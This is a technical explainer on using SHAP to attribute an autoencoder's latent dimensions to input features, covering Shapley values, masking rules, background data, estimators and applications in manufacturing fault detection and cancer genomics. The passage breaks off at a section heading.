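# Using SHAP to attribute an autoencoder's latent dimensions to input features: what the background data and the masking rule make the attributions mean

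## Autoencoders, Shapley values and the problem of an absent input

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for dividing a machine-learning model's output among its inputs. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses many inputs into a few numbers and then reconstructs the inputs from them. Engineers and scientists combine the two to learn how the inputs contribute to the compressed numbers. For each sample, SHAP assigns every input a positive or negative share of each compressed number, called the input's attribution. The size of the attributions depends on how one chooses to define removing an input.

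### The autoencoder and its nameless numbers

Most neural networks train on examples with answers attached. An autoencoder needs no answers, because the output it should produce is its own input. Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, divides it into three parts. The encoder is a function $f_{\text{enc}}$ that maps an input vector $x$ of $d$ numbers to a shorter vector $z$ of $k$ numbers. That shorter vector is the latent vector, and each of its coordinates is a latent dimension. The decoder $f_{\text{dec}}$ maps $z$ back to a vector of the original length. Training adjusts the weights of both functions together to shrink the reconstruction loss, most often the mean squared error over the $n$ training samples:

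$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|x^{(i)} - f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(x^{(i)}))\right\|^2$$

If $z$ were as long as $x$, the network could copy its input through unchanged. A shorter $z$ forces it to compress the input. Michelucci's demonstration uses images of handwritten digits, 784 pixels each. With 8 latent values, a 4 is rebuilt as a 9 and a 2 as something close to a 3. With 16, the rebuilt digits are imperfect but nearly always legible, and with 64 they are much better.

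*CLAIRE* (Ghahramani and Zhou, 2026) describes a typical industrial use, a fault detector for manufacturing. One of its two datasets comes from a semiconductor plant and has more than 500 sensor readings per sample. The encoder has a layer of 128 neurons followed by a layer of 64, which reduces each sample to 64 latent values. After training, Ghahramani and Zhou discard the decoder and pass the latent values to a downstream classifier that predicts success or failure. They then run SHAP on the encoder to find which sensors drive its latent dimensions.

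They need a tool for this because latent dimensions have no names. A column in the sensor table has a heading, such as pressure or temperature, but a latent dimension has only an index, and the reconstruction loss doesn't determine what it represents. Swapping dimensions 3 and 17 at the encoder's output and swapping them back at the decoder's input leaves the loss unchanged. So does any rotation or stretch that the decoder can undo. *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2026) describes latent coordinates as "defined up to invertible transformations". Ghahramani and Zhou add further terms to their loss, including a penalty on the variance of the latent values and a term for classification error. These push the latent vector as a whole towards compactness and towards separating good products from bad ones, but they don't determine what any particular coordinate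 represents either.

Examples from trained autoencoders also suggest that a single latent dimension may not represent a distinct property. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) compresses galaxy images to 32 numbers, then decodes vectors with only one nonzero number. Some of the resulting images show elongated sources at various angles and others show rounder ones, and the textbook warns that a latent dimension need not match anything physical. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) compresses whole-brain MRI scans to eight values and cautions against reading any of them as the hippocampus or another structure, because each depends on the entire brain volume. In *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói* (2026), the best of 64 latent dimensions scored 0.606 by itself at telling delayed trips from punctual ones, while all 64 together scored 0.771, on a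 scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The astronomy textbook examines a latent dimension through the decoder's output, decoding one value at a time. SHAP relates the dimension to the input features, using a formula from economics.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in the early 1950s as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation. A game in this sense consists of a set $N$ of players and a function $v(S)$ that states what each coalition $S$, each subset of the players, can earn. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines the value through a thought experiment. The players arrive one at a time in a random order, all orders being equally likely, and each player collects whatever his arrival adds to the earnings of those already there. A player's value is the average of what he collects. As a formula:

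$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what player $i$ adds to coalition $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

The sum can be worked out by hand for two players. Suppose Anna alone earns 10, Ben alone earns 4, the two together earn 20, and the empty group earns 0. There are two orders, each with probability one half. Anna adds 10 if she comes first and $20 - 4 = 16$ if she comes second, so her value is $\tfrac12 \cdot 10 + \tfrac12 \cdot 16 = 13$. Ben adds 4 if he comes first and $20 - 10 = 10$ if he comes second, so his value is 7. The values must sum to 20 because the players' additions sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing) = 20$ in every order.

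Shapley's own illustration involves gloves. A left and a right glove together sell for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless, so with one owner of each, the values are 50 cents apiece. If a second owner of a right glove joins, a right-glove owner adds value only by arriving after the left-glove owner and before the other right-glove owner, which happens in one order out of six. The values become about 17 cents for each right glove and 67 cents for the left one. Each right glove is physically as useful as before, but its value is lower because it now has a substitute.

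Shapley proved that no other division satisfies a few simple postulates. Equivalent players receive equal amounts, the amounts add up to the total, and a player's value in a combination of two games is the sum of his values in each. These postulates assume that $v$ is already known. In the glove market, $v$ can be looked up from prices, but a trained encoder doesn't come with a value for each subset of its input features.

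### Turning a model's output into a game

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP as a common framework for several existing ways of explaining predictions. SHAP treats the input features as players and divides the output of a model $f$ on one sample $x$ among them. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known, and the Shapley formula uses these values to compute each feature's attribution $\phi_i$.

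The property that makes the result easy to read is additivity, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_0 = v(\varnothing)$ is the base value, the output with every feature missing, which in SHAP is the average output over the data. The attributions therefore account for the difference between this sample's output and the average output. (Shapley's postulate about sums of games is also called additivity, but the two properties have little to do with each other.) *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that the output on a single reference input could serve as the base value instead, but finds the average easier to interpret because the choice of reference can be arbitrary.

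Each latent dimension of an encoder is a separate game with its own base value. Suppose latent dimension 17 averages 0.40 over the data and equals 1.10 for one wafer. The sensors' attributions for that dimension and wafer then sum to 0.70. An attribution of 0.25 means that adding the sensor raises the value by 0.25 on average, over all orders in which the sensors can be added. The same sensor may have a negative attribution for dimension 18.

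For a linear model with independent inputs, $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$, the Shapley value of input $i$ is $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, its weight times its deviation from the mean. The base value is $b + \sum_j w_j E[x_j]$. Lundberg and Lee give it as $b$ alone, but the base value and attributions then add up to $f(x)$ only when the weighted means sum to zero, as they do when every input has mean zero.

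Lundberg and Lee also carry over a uniqueness theorem. Only the Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent feature gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are doing, its attribution must not fall. The theorem holds for a given rule about what a missing feature does to the input. A different rule defines a different game with a different unique answer, so the theorem does not establish one correct set of attributions for a given model and sample, although people sometimes read it that way.

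Additivity doesn't help to choose between masking rules either. Shapley values always sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, so any rule that sets $v(\varnothing)$ to the average output and $v(N)$ to $f(x)$ satisfies it, however the rule treats the coalitions in between.

### Why an input cannot simply be left out

The value $v(S)$ is defined as the model's output when some inputs are unknown, but an ordinary neural network has no such output. The first layer of an encoder computes $\sigma(Wx + b)$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ a vector of constants and $\sigma$ a fixed nonlinear function. Computing $Wx$ requires a number in every position of $x$, and leaving an input out of the sum is the same as setting it to zero.

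Zero is a value like any other. In an image it is a shade of grey at the end of the scale, and on a thermometer its meaning depends on the unit. If a model adds 2 for every degree and zero stands for "absent", a reading of 20 degrees Celsius gets an attribution of 40. If the same model is rewritten in kelvin, with the constant adjusted so that all its outputs stay identical, the attribution becomes about 586. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) objects to an all-zeros baseline for this reason, since the meaning of zero can be arbitrary and this makes the attributions arbitrary too. Using the feature's average instead avoids the problem with units, but it still represents absence with a single value, and for a feature that is always 0 or 1, the average is a value that never occurs.

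Another option is to train a new model without the missing features. An older method, Shapley regression values, does this for linear models, but it needs a model for every subset of the features, which means about a million models for 20 features. Autoencoders add a second problem that more computing power can't solve. Training leaves the latent coordinates free to rotate and change places, so dimension 17 of a retrained encoder may have nothing to do with dimension 17 of the original, and subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói* gives some evidence of this. It trained five encoders on different portions of the data, and when their latent vectors are plotted on one plane, the points fall into five lobes, one for each encoder.

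The remaining option is to fill the gap by keeping the trained encoder and the actual values of the known features, putting plausible numbers in the other positions, and averaging the output over many such fillings. Most SHAP software does some version of this, but "plausible" can mean two things.

### Two ways to fill the gap

Independent masking takes the missing values from background data, a set of rows that usually comes from the training set, and pays no attention to the features that stay:

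$$v(S) = E_{Z}\bigl[f(x_S, Z_{\text{rest}})\bigr], \qquad Z \text{ drawn from the background data}$$

Conditional masking uses values that are likely given the features that stay:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

For example, two thermometers on the same pipe might usually read about 60 degrees but both read 90 in the sample being explained. If only the first reading is known, independent masking keeps it at 90 and fills in the second from ordinary rows, so most inputs to the encoder pair a 90 with a reading near 60. Conditional masking fills in the second with readings that occur when the first is 90, and these are also near 90.

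Names for the masking rules vary between papers. Independent masking is also called "marginal" or "interventional", and conditional masking "observational". Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write the interventional version as $E[f(x) \mid do(S)]$, using the notation of causal inference, because the analyst sets the features in $S$ directly and so breaks their connection with the other features. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) lists a third, baseline version, which uses a single reference input instead of a distribution and is therefore the same as independent masking with one background row.

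A small model of Chen and colleagues' shows how the choice reaches the attributions. It has three inputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the output is $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, and the sample to explain is $(1, 1, 1)$. Let $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.8 and let $x_1$ be independent of both. Then $x_1$ always adds exactly 1, under either rule, and can stay out of the way. For the other two, knowing that one equals 1 makes the expected value of the other 0.8, which conditional masking uses and independent masking ignores:

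| Known features | $v(S)$, independent masking | $v(S)$, conditional masking |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ only | 2 | 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4 |
| $x_3$ only | 3 | 3 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6 |
| both | 5 | 5 |

The rest of the calculation works as it did for Anna and Ben. Under independent masking, $x_2$ adds 2 whether it comes first or second, so its attribution is 2, and that of $x_3$ is 3. Under conditional masking, $x_2$ adds 4.4 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, an average of 2.4, while $x_3$ gets 2.6. Both columns begin at 0 and end at 5, so both pairs of attributions pass the additivity check. Conditional masking moves 0.4 from $x_3$ to $x_2$, which is a distortion or an improvement depending on what one wants the attribution to measure.

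The columns agree when the correlation is zero. For any model with independent inputs, knowing some inputs doesn't change the likely values of the others, so filling in the absent features based on the known ones gives the same result as filling them in without using the known ones, as long as the background rows follow the same distribution as the data.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) define SHAP values by the conditional expectation $E[f(z) \mid z_S]$, then simplify the computation in two optional steps. The first assumes that the features are independent and replaces the conditional expectation with an average over the marginal distribution of the missing features, which is independent masking. The second also assumes that the model is linear and replaces that average with a single run of the model with every missing feature set to its mean. Chen and colleagues point out that the method used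 in practice is interventional and approximates the conditional definition.

Later authors disagree about which half of the paper to follow. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) identifies SHAP with the conditional definition. So does *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which calls that version standard and sets the marginal one aside. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead write $v(S)$ with background rows and treat the handling of absent features as a modelling decision, not merely a numerical approximation. Ghahramani and Zhou use the SHAP software's independent option for their encoder.

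The disagreement between the two value functions would hardly matter for models whose inputs are close to independent, but autoencoders are about the worst case. An encoder can compress hundreds of sensor readings into 64 numbers with little loss only because the readings carry overlapping information. If the readings were unrelated and equally variable, the compression would lose most of what they recorded. Ghahramani and Zhou recommend autoencoders for industrial data because such data are redundant and highly correlated. The data people use autoencoders on therefore don't meet the independence condition under which the two value functions agree.

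## How SHAP is run on an encoder, step by step

Ghahramani and Zhou use independent masking on this kind of redundant data and give their procedure as a short algorithm that is easy to copy. Two of its lines, the one that picks the background rows and the one that builds the masker, largely determine what the attributions mean. The rest is bookkeeping and a large amount of arithmetic that the SHAP library does internally.

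### CLAIRE's encoder and classifier

Ghahramani and Zhou train CLAIRE in two phases. The first produces the encoder by training a denoising autoencoder. They corrupt each row of sensor readings before passing it to the encoder, and the loss compares the reconstruction with the clean row. The network therefore can't simply copy its input and has to use some sensors' readings to repair others. A small classifier trains at the same time and adds a classification term to the loss.

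In the second phase, they freeze the encoder and train a different classifier, a support vector machine, on the latent values. The support vector machine stores latent vectors from the training set and computes the similarity between a new vector $z$ and each stored vector $z'$ as $\exp(-\gamma\|z-z'\|^2)$, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance. It then uses a weighted sum of these similarities to predict success or failure.

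The semiconductor dataset is SECOM. The other dataset, the Tennessee Eastman Process, comes from a simulated chemical plant with 52 process variables, and its encoder has 32 latent dimensions instead of 64. On SECOM, the whole pipeline reached 94% accuracy, compared with 84% for a support vector machine on the raw readings and 86% with a standard autoencoder.

Ghahramani and Zhou use SHAP to "explain the internal decision logic" of this system, and they expect the results to help with root-cause analysis, checks by domain experts and regulatory compliance. But they run SHAP only on the encoder, so it does not explain the support vector machine that makes the decision.

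### From a trained encoder to masked inputs

Their algorithm has six steps:

1. Wrap the trained encoder as a standalone function that takes a row of readings and returns the latent values.
2. Take the first rows of the training set as background data.
3. Build a masker from those rows with `shap.maskers.Independent`.
4. Build an explainer from the encoder and the masker with `shap.Explainer`.
5. Run the explainer on the first rows of the test set.
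6. Plot the attributions for a few latent dimensions, one plot each.

Ghahramani and Zhou don't report how many background rows or test rows they used. The first rows of a file may not represent the rest, depending on how the file is sorted.

The masker does its work between steps 4 and 5. Take the two thermometers on one pipe again and add a pressure gauge and a flow meter. Suppose the background data have only two rows, and the coalition consists of thermometer A and the pressure gauge:

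| | Thermometer A | Thermometer B | Pressure | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample to explain | 90 | 90 | 3.1 | 12 |
| Background row 1 | 61 | 60 | 2.4 | 15 |
| Background row 2 | 58 | 59 | 2.0 | 11 |
| Masked input 1 | 90 | 60 | 3.1 | 15 |
| Masked input 2 | 90 | 59 | 3.1 | 11 |

Each masked input keeps the sample's values for the features in coalition $S$ and takes the other values from one background row. With two background rows, the encoder runs on both masked inputs, and the average of its outputs is $v(S)$. According to SHAP's documentation, the masker returns one masked input per background row, so 100 rows would give 100 masked inputs per coalition.

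All the absent values in a masked input come from the same background row. Thermometer B's 60 always appears with a flow of 15, and its 59 with a flow of 11. The word "independent" in the masker's name is a little misleading, because the masker chooses the absent readings without regard to the readings that stay but preserves the absent readings' relations with one another.

The marginal imputer in shapiq, another Python library, also draws whole rows by default, but the user can set it to shuffle each column separately, which breaks the relations among the absent features too. The two methods can give different base values. Suppose a latent dimension measures the gap between the thermometers, $|A - B|$. The gap is 1 in both background rows, so drawing whole rows gives a base value of 1. If shuffling pairs 61 with 59 and 58 with 60, the base value becomes 2. Drawing whole rows guarantees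 that the base value is the encoder's average output on real data.

The same latent dimension is simple enough to finish by hand. Pressure and flow don't affect it, so their attributions are zero and only the thermometers remain:

- With neither thermometer known, the average gap is 1.
- With only A known, the gaps are $|90-60| = 30$ and $|90-59| = 31$, which average 30.5.
- With only B known, they are $|61-90| = 29$ and $|58-90| = 32$, which also average 30.5.
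- With both known, the gap is 0.

Thermometer A adds 29.5 if it comes first and subtracts 30.5 if it comes second. Its attribution is the average, $-0.5$, and thermometer B gets the same. The two attributions sum to $-1$, which is this sample's output of 0 minus the base value of 1. The data contain no gaps of about 30, and in this case their effects nearly cancel.

SHAP's independent masker can shrink the background without the user noticing. By default, it keeps at most 100 rows and subsamples any larger table, so a user who passes in 1,000 carefully chosen rows gets attributions based on only 100 of them. According to SHAP's *Release notes*, the library began logging a message about this only in version 0.52.0, from May 2026.

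### From the array of attributions to a ranking

The explainer returns a three-dimensional array with one number for each combination of sample, feature and latent dimension. For 200 wafers, 500 sensors and 64 latent dimensions, that makes 6.4 million attributions. The expression `shap_values[:,:,5]` picks out the table for latent dimension 5, with a row for each wafer and a column for each sensor. (Until version 0.45.0, in March 2024, some of the library's explainers returned a list of tables for a model with several outputs, so older code may index the result differently.)

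Ghahramani and Zhou draw a beeswarm plot for each of latent dimensions 0, 5, 10 and 15. Each plot has a line for each sensor, with a dot for each sample whose horizontal position shows the attribution. In the library's standard version, the dot's colour shows the sensor's reading, red for high and blue for low, so red dots on the left mean that high readings lower the latent value. Ghahramani and Zhou instead describe red as a positive attribution and blue as a negative one, which the position already shows. Under that description, the colours would not show whether high readings raise or lower the latent value.

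To get from millions of attributions to one list of sensors, they average the absolute values over the test samples and then over the latent dimensions. With $m$ samples and $k$ latent dimensions, the importance of feature $i$ is

$$I_i = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{l=1}^{k}\left|\phi_i^{(j,l)}\right|$$

where $\phi_i^{(j,l)}$ is the attribution of feature $i$ for sample $j$ and latent dimension $l$. Without the absolute values, there would be almost nothing left to rank. Under independent masking, exchanging the sample and a background row flips the sign of every attribution. If both come from the same population, the signed attributions of any feature therefore average to zero, however strongly the encoder depends on it.

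The top five features for each dataset are:

| Rank | SECOM | Importance | Tennessee Eastman | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feature 13 | 0.0380 | Feature 17 | 0.1004 |
| 2 | Feature 5 | 0.0368 | Feature 49 | 0.0752 |
| 3 | Feature 24 | 0.0356 | Feature 51 | 0.0641 |
| 4 | Feature 12 | 0.0286 | Feature 50 | 0.0479 |
| 5 | Feature 15 | 0.0282 | Feature 12 | 0.0424 |

Feature 17 ranks first by a wide margin on the chemical plant data. On SECOM the top three features are within 7% of each other, and Ghahramani and Zhou give no error estimates, so a different set of background or test rows might well reorder them. The two columns can't be compared with each other because they come from different encoders with different latent scales, and because on SECOM the attributions for each latent value are divided among far more features.

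Averaging over latent dimensions also hides how much the feature rankings differ between them. In SECOM's latent dimension 0, Feature 13 scores 0.0801 and Feature 5 scores 0.0712. In dimension 1 the order reverses, with 0.0283 for Feature 13 and 0.0558 for Feature 5. Feature 4 is among the three strongest contributors to dimension 0 but is not in the overall top ten. For the chemical plant, Feature 17 ranks first overall but scores 0.0593 in dimension 0, behind Feature 51 with 0.0821 and Feature 16 with 0.0796.

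Each dimension's scale also affects the average, because attributions are in the units of the latent dimension. A dimension whose values spread twice as widely counts twice as much. CLAIRE's penalty on latent variance discourages wide spreads but doesn't make the spread equal across dimensions. Dividing each dimension's attributions by its standard deviation before averaging would remove the effect and might produce a different list.

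### Estimating Shapley values for hundreds of features

The Shapley formula requires $v(S)$ for every coalition. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, so using 100 background rows takes 102,400 encoder runs. The chemical plant's 52 variables have about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ coalitions, and 500 sensors have about $3 \times 10^{150}$. The library's exact estimator evaluates every coalition, ordering them so that consecutive coalitions differ as little as possible, but SHAP's documentation recommends it only for fewer than about 15 features that differ from the background, and anything larger needs an approximation.

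Step 4 of Ghahramani and Zhou's algorithm doesn't specify an estimator, so the library's "auto" setting chooses one. In an older copy of SHAP's *_explainer.py*, that setting first looks for a model-specific method, such as one for linear models or decision trees. For any other function with an independent masker, it uses the exact estimator for up to 10 features and the permutation estimator for more. The current documentation describes "auto" only as trying to make the best choice and gives no threshold. If the old rule still applies, SHAP used the permutation estimator for both of CLAIRE's encoders.

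**Permutation.** This estimator follows Shapley's story of players arriving in random order, but with a sample of the orders instead of all of them. It starts with every feature absent, switches the features to the sample's values one at a time in a random order, and credits each with the change in the encoder's average output. Then it does the same in the reverse order and averages the two results. According to SHAP's documentation, one such cycle evaluates $2(d+1)$ coalitions on all the background rows. For 500 features and 100 rows, the cost of one cycle for one sample is

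$$2 \times (500 + 1) \times 100 = 100{,}200 \text{ encoder runs.}$$

With 500 inputs and layers of 128 and 64 neurons, an encoder run takes about 72,000 multiplications, so the whole cycle takes about 7 billion, or on the order of a second on an ordinary computer. Each run returns all 64 latent values, so explaining 64 latent dimensions takes hardly more computation than explaining one. The chemical plant example needs only 10,600 runs per sample. The library needs fewer runs when a feature has the same value in the sample and the background, as often happens in data with many zeros.

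When two features have an effect only in combination, whichever comes second in a pass is credited with all of it. The reverse pass swaps their order, so averaging the two passes gives each feature half the effect, exactly as the Shapley formula does. A single cycle of both passes is therefore exact for models in which features interact at most in pairs.

Neural networks rarely stay within that limit. One neuron with the output $\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ is enough to exceed it. Functions that cut off negative values like this are common in neural networks, and CLAIRE uses a variant that shrinks them instead. If the sample is $(1,1,1)$ and the only background row is $(0,0,0)$, the output is 1 when all three inputs are present and 0 otherwise, so each input should receive one third. A cycle in the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$ gives the whole 1 to $x_3$ on the way forward and to $x_1$ on the way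 back, which averages to estimates of $\tfrac12$, 0 and $\tfrac12$. These still sum to 1, so the additivity check passes. The estimates move towards one third each only with more cycles in other random orders.

The number of cycles depends on the limit on evaluations per sample. Documentation from Tessl, a company that makes tools for AI-assisted programming, gives the permutation estimator's default limit as 500. One cycle over 500 features takes about 1,000 evaluations, so the user has to raise the limit to complete even one cycle for an encoder with that many inputs. Ghahramani and Zhou's published algorithm sets no limit of its own. They also drop sensors with missing readings before training and don't report how many remain, so how much computation their run took is unknown.

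By default, the R function *permshap* computes exact values for up to eight features. Above that, it samples feature orders until the estimates are precise enough and reports a standard error with each. These errors measure only the uncertainty from sampling the orders, with the background data taken as given, so a small standard error doesn't show that the background was a good one.

**Kernel SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee's own general-purpose estimator treats the problem as a regression. It draws coalitions, computes $v(S)$ for each and fits the line $v(S) \approx \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i$ through the results, giving each coalition the weight

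$$w(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, which forces the fit to match the base value and the actual output. If the regression includes all coalitions, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In practice it uses only a small sample of them. SHAP's default is $2d + 2048$ coalitions, or 3,048 for 500 features. With 100 background rows, that means 304,800 encoder runs per explained sample, about as many as three permutation cycles require.

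**Deep SHAP** uses the encoder's layers, whereas exact enumeration, permutation and Kernel SHAP treat the encoder as a black box. It builds on DeepLIFT, which runs the network on the sample and on a background row, records how much each neuron's activation differs between them, and passes shares of the output difference back to the inputs. Deep SHAP averages the result over the background rows. It is meant to give the same attributions as independent masking, but it never runs the network on a mixture of sample and background.

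Deep SHAP is an approximation because of the rule it uses to split each neuron's change in output among its inputs. Suppose a neuron has the output $\max(0,\ 2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the sample is $(1,1)$ and the background row is $(0,0)$. The output is 1 with only $x_1$ present, 0 with only $x_2$, and 2 with both, so the exact Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. In Deep SHAP, $x_1$ gets two thirds of the output's rise of 2, because it contributes 2 of the 3 by which the sum inside the brackets rises. This gives 1.33 and 0.67. Each pair of values adds up to 2, but the split is different. More background rows won't remove this difference, because the rule causes it, not sampling.

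The main advantage of this method is speed. According to SHAP's documentation, running time grows in proportion to the number of background rows, and the number of features affects it almost only through the size of the network. Each backward pass starts from a single output, so it must be repeated for each latent dimension. With 100 background rows and 64 dimensions, this takes about 6,400 backward passes, far fewer than 100,200 forward runs.

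**Gradient-based estimation.** SHAP's *API Reference* also lists an explainer that uses expected gradients. It picks random points on the straight lines between the sample and the background rows, measures the output's slope with respect to each input there, and multiplies that slope by the input's difference from the background. For the neuron above, the output is flat over the first third of the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, then has slopes of 2 and 1 with respect to the two inputs. The attributions are again 1.33 and 0.67. Expected gradients estimate a continuous relative of the Shapley value, so even unlimited sampling wouldn't bring them to the Shapley values of 1.5 and 0.5.

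For an encoder like CLAIRE's, the permutation estimator is computationally practical with a few dozen cycles and has no built-in error of this kind. A quick way to test the whole pipeline is to replace the encoder with a linear function whose weights are known and compare the results with the weight-times-deviation formula, which SHAP's source code also uses for linear models.

### Making the encoder deterministic

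Every estimator assumes that the same masked input always produces the same latent values. Some common parts of neural networks violate this assumption until the user switches the network from training mode to evaluation mode.

CLAIRE applies dropout after each layer, which silences a random 30% of the neurons during training. If dropout stays on while SHAP runs, the difference in output between two coalitions includes the effect of silencing different neurons, and the estimator attributes that effect to whichever sensor was being added.

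Batch normalisation can do more damage if the encoder is in training mode. It rescales a neuron's weighted sum by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. In evaluation mode, these are fixed averages from training, but in training mode they are computed from the current batch. Suppose that batch is the 100 masked inputs of one coalition. The features in the coalition have the same values throughout the batch, so they add the same constant to the neuron's weighted sum in every row, and subtracting the batch mean removes it. The encoder's output then doesn't depend on those features at all. Batches that mix several coalitions weaken the effect, but each output still depends on the other rows in the batch.

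According to SHAP's documentation for the Deep SHAP explainer, the model must not be in training mode, and the software looks for the training-mode switch in models built with Keras, a neural-network library. With PyTorch, the user turns training mode off by calling `encoder.eval()`. Ghahramani and Zhou's algorithm doesn't include this step, though their code may. A quick test is to encode the same row alone and within a batch, and check that the latent values agree.

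The wrapper in step 1 needs a similar check. During training, CLAIRE applies dropout and batch normalisation to the latent vector before passing it to the decoder. A wrapper that stops before the last normalisation returns values on a different scale from one that includes it. The sensible place to stop is where the classifier takes its input.

Variational autoencoders are random by design. The encoder returns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent dimension, and the latent value is drawn as $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. Evaluation mode doesn't necessarily turn this sampling off. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and a sensor has no effect on the dimension. Averaging over 100 background rows reduces the noise in each $v(S)$ to a standard deviation of 0.05. After one permutation cycle, the sensor's attribution also varies around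 zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its mean absolute attribution would be about 0.04, enough to rank it first on CLAIRE's SECOM list.

Explaining the mean $\mu$ instead of the sampled value removes the problem, and the rest of the system often uses $\mu$ too. For example, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026) feed their classifier the mean in *XOmiVAE-Inspired Transcriptomic Analysis of Chronic Pruritus of Unknown Origin*.

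### Earlier uses in cancer research

Genomics researchers were applying SHAP to encoders by 2021, before CLAIRE, to find out which genes their compressed representations relied on. In *XOmiVAE*, Withnell, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a variational autoencoder with a classifier on tumour and normal tissue samples from 33 types of cancer. It compresses the activity of 58,043 genes to 128 latent dimensions. They modified Deep SHAP so that it could explain either the predicted tumour type or a component of $\mu$. Deep SHAP is faster than the permutation method, which would have taken 11.6 million encoder runs per sample for a single cycle with 100 background rows.

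One of their tests used latent dimension 78, whose meaning they could check because it differed strongly between samples from women and men. Deep SHAP's five top genes for this dimension included XIST, which helps silence one of the two X chromosomes in female cells. This is encouraging but not decisive. XIST ranked fourth with a score of 0.00030, all five scores fell between 0.00029 and 0.00031, and the other four genes aren't on a sex chromosome. A biologist who didn't already know that the dimension differed by sex would have had no reason to pick XIST from the list.

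Withnell and colleagues also found that the top genes for a given dimension change with the samples. For lung tumours, the top genes for dimension 42 were mostly involved in immune responses, while for breast tumours many were involved in blood circulation. A method that only inspects the encoder's weights would return the same genes for both tumour types. SHAP measures what a feature contributes on particular samples relative to a particular background, so a list of top genes for dimension 42 is incomplete unless it specifies the samples and the background.

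*CustOmics* (Benkirane, Pradat and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to several kinds of molecular data at once. Each kind has its own autoencoder, and these feed a central variational autoencoder. Benkirane and colleagues compute attributions after the separate autoencoders are trained individually and again after joint training. A gene can gain or lose importance between the two stages because the encoder has learned to rely on the other data too.

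In *Identification of cancer risk groups through multi-omics integration*, a study of glioma and breast cancer, Braytee, He and colleagues (2024) report signed values, such as 0.0170 for the chromosome region 9p21.3 and $-0.0243$ for 4q12 in the glioma data. They take a positive sign to mean that the feature raises the latent variable and a negative sign to mean that it lowers it. That reading is correct for a single patient. If the values are averages over patients, the sign depends on both the encoder and how those patients differ from the background, since the average would be zero if the two groups were alike.

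Deep SHAP does not work with every implementation. For example, Zou and colleagues could not compute Deep SHAP values for the version of XOmiVAE they adapted to 12 skin samples. They instead ranked genes by a score that combines the encoder's weights, the correlations between genes and latent values, and differences in gene activity. They warn that these rankings are not comparable with XOmiVAE's. They also computed SHAP values for three other classifiers trained on the same data, but those values describe the classifiers, not the encoder.

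### Explaining the reconstruction error instead

SHAP can also explain an autoencoder's reconstructed output. Many fault detectors have no classifier and flag the rows that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for these detectors. The method picks the features with the largest reconstruction errors and uses Kernel SHAP to attribute each one's reconstructed value to the other input features. Attributions that push the reconstructed value away from the true value count as contributing to the anomaly, and those that pull it closer count as offsetting it.

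Their example is a prescription for a large amount of painkillers to a 30-year-old man with no other illnesses who was recently in a car accident. If the autoencoder reconstructs a much smaller amount, the man's age and good health might have pulled the reconstructed amount down, contributing to the anomaly, while the accident might have pulled it up towards the true amount, offsetting the anomaly.

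The choice of background matters when SHAP explains an autoencoder's reconstruction, just as it does for an encoder, but the output is much easier to interpret. Unlike a latent dimension, a reconstructed drug amount has a name, a unit and a true value to compare it with. However, this method needs the decoder, which CLAIRE discards after training. Its attributions explain why the autoencoder reconstructs a row poorly, but CLAIRE's classifier uses the latent values, not the reconstruction.

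## The case for independent masking: explain the encoder itself

Lundberg and Lee presented independent masking as an approximation to a conditional expectation that is hard to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that independent masking is the right definition and the conditional expectation is the wrong one. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better approximations to the conditional version. Their argument depends on distinguishing a sensor from the slot in the encoder's input that holds its reading.

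### Sensors and input slots

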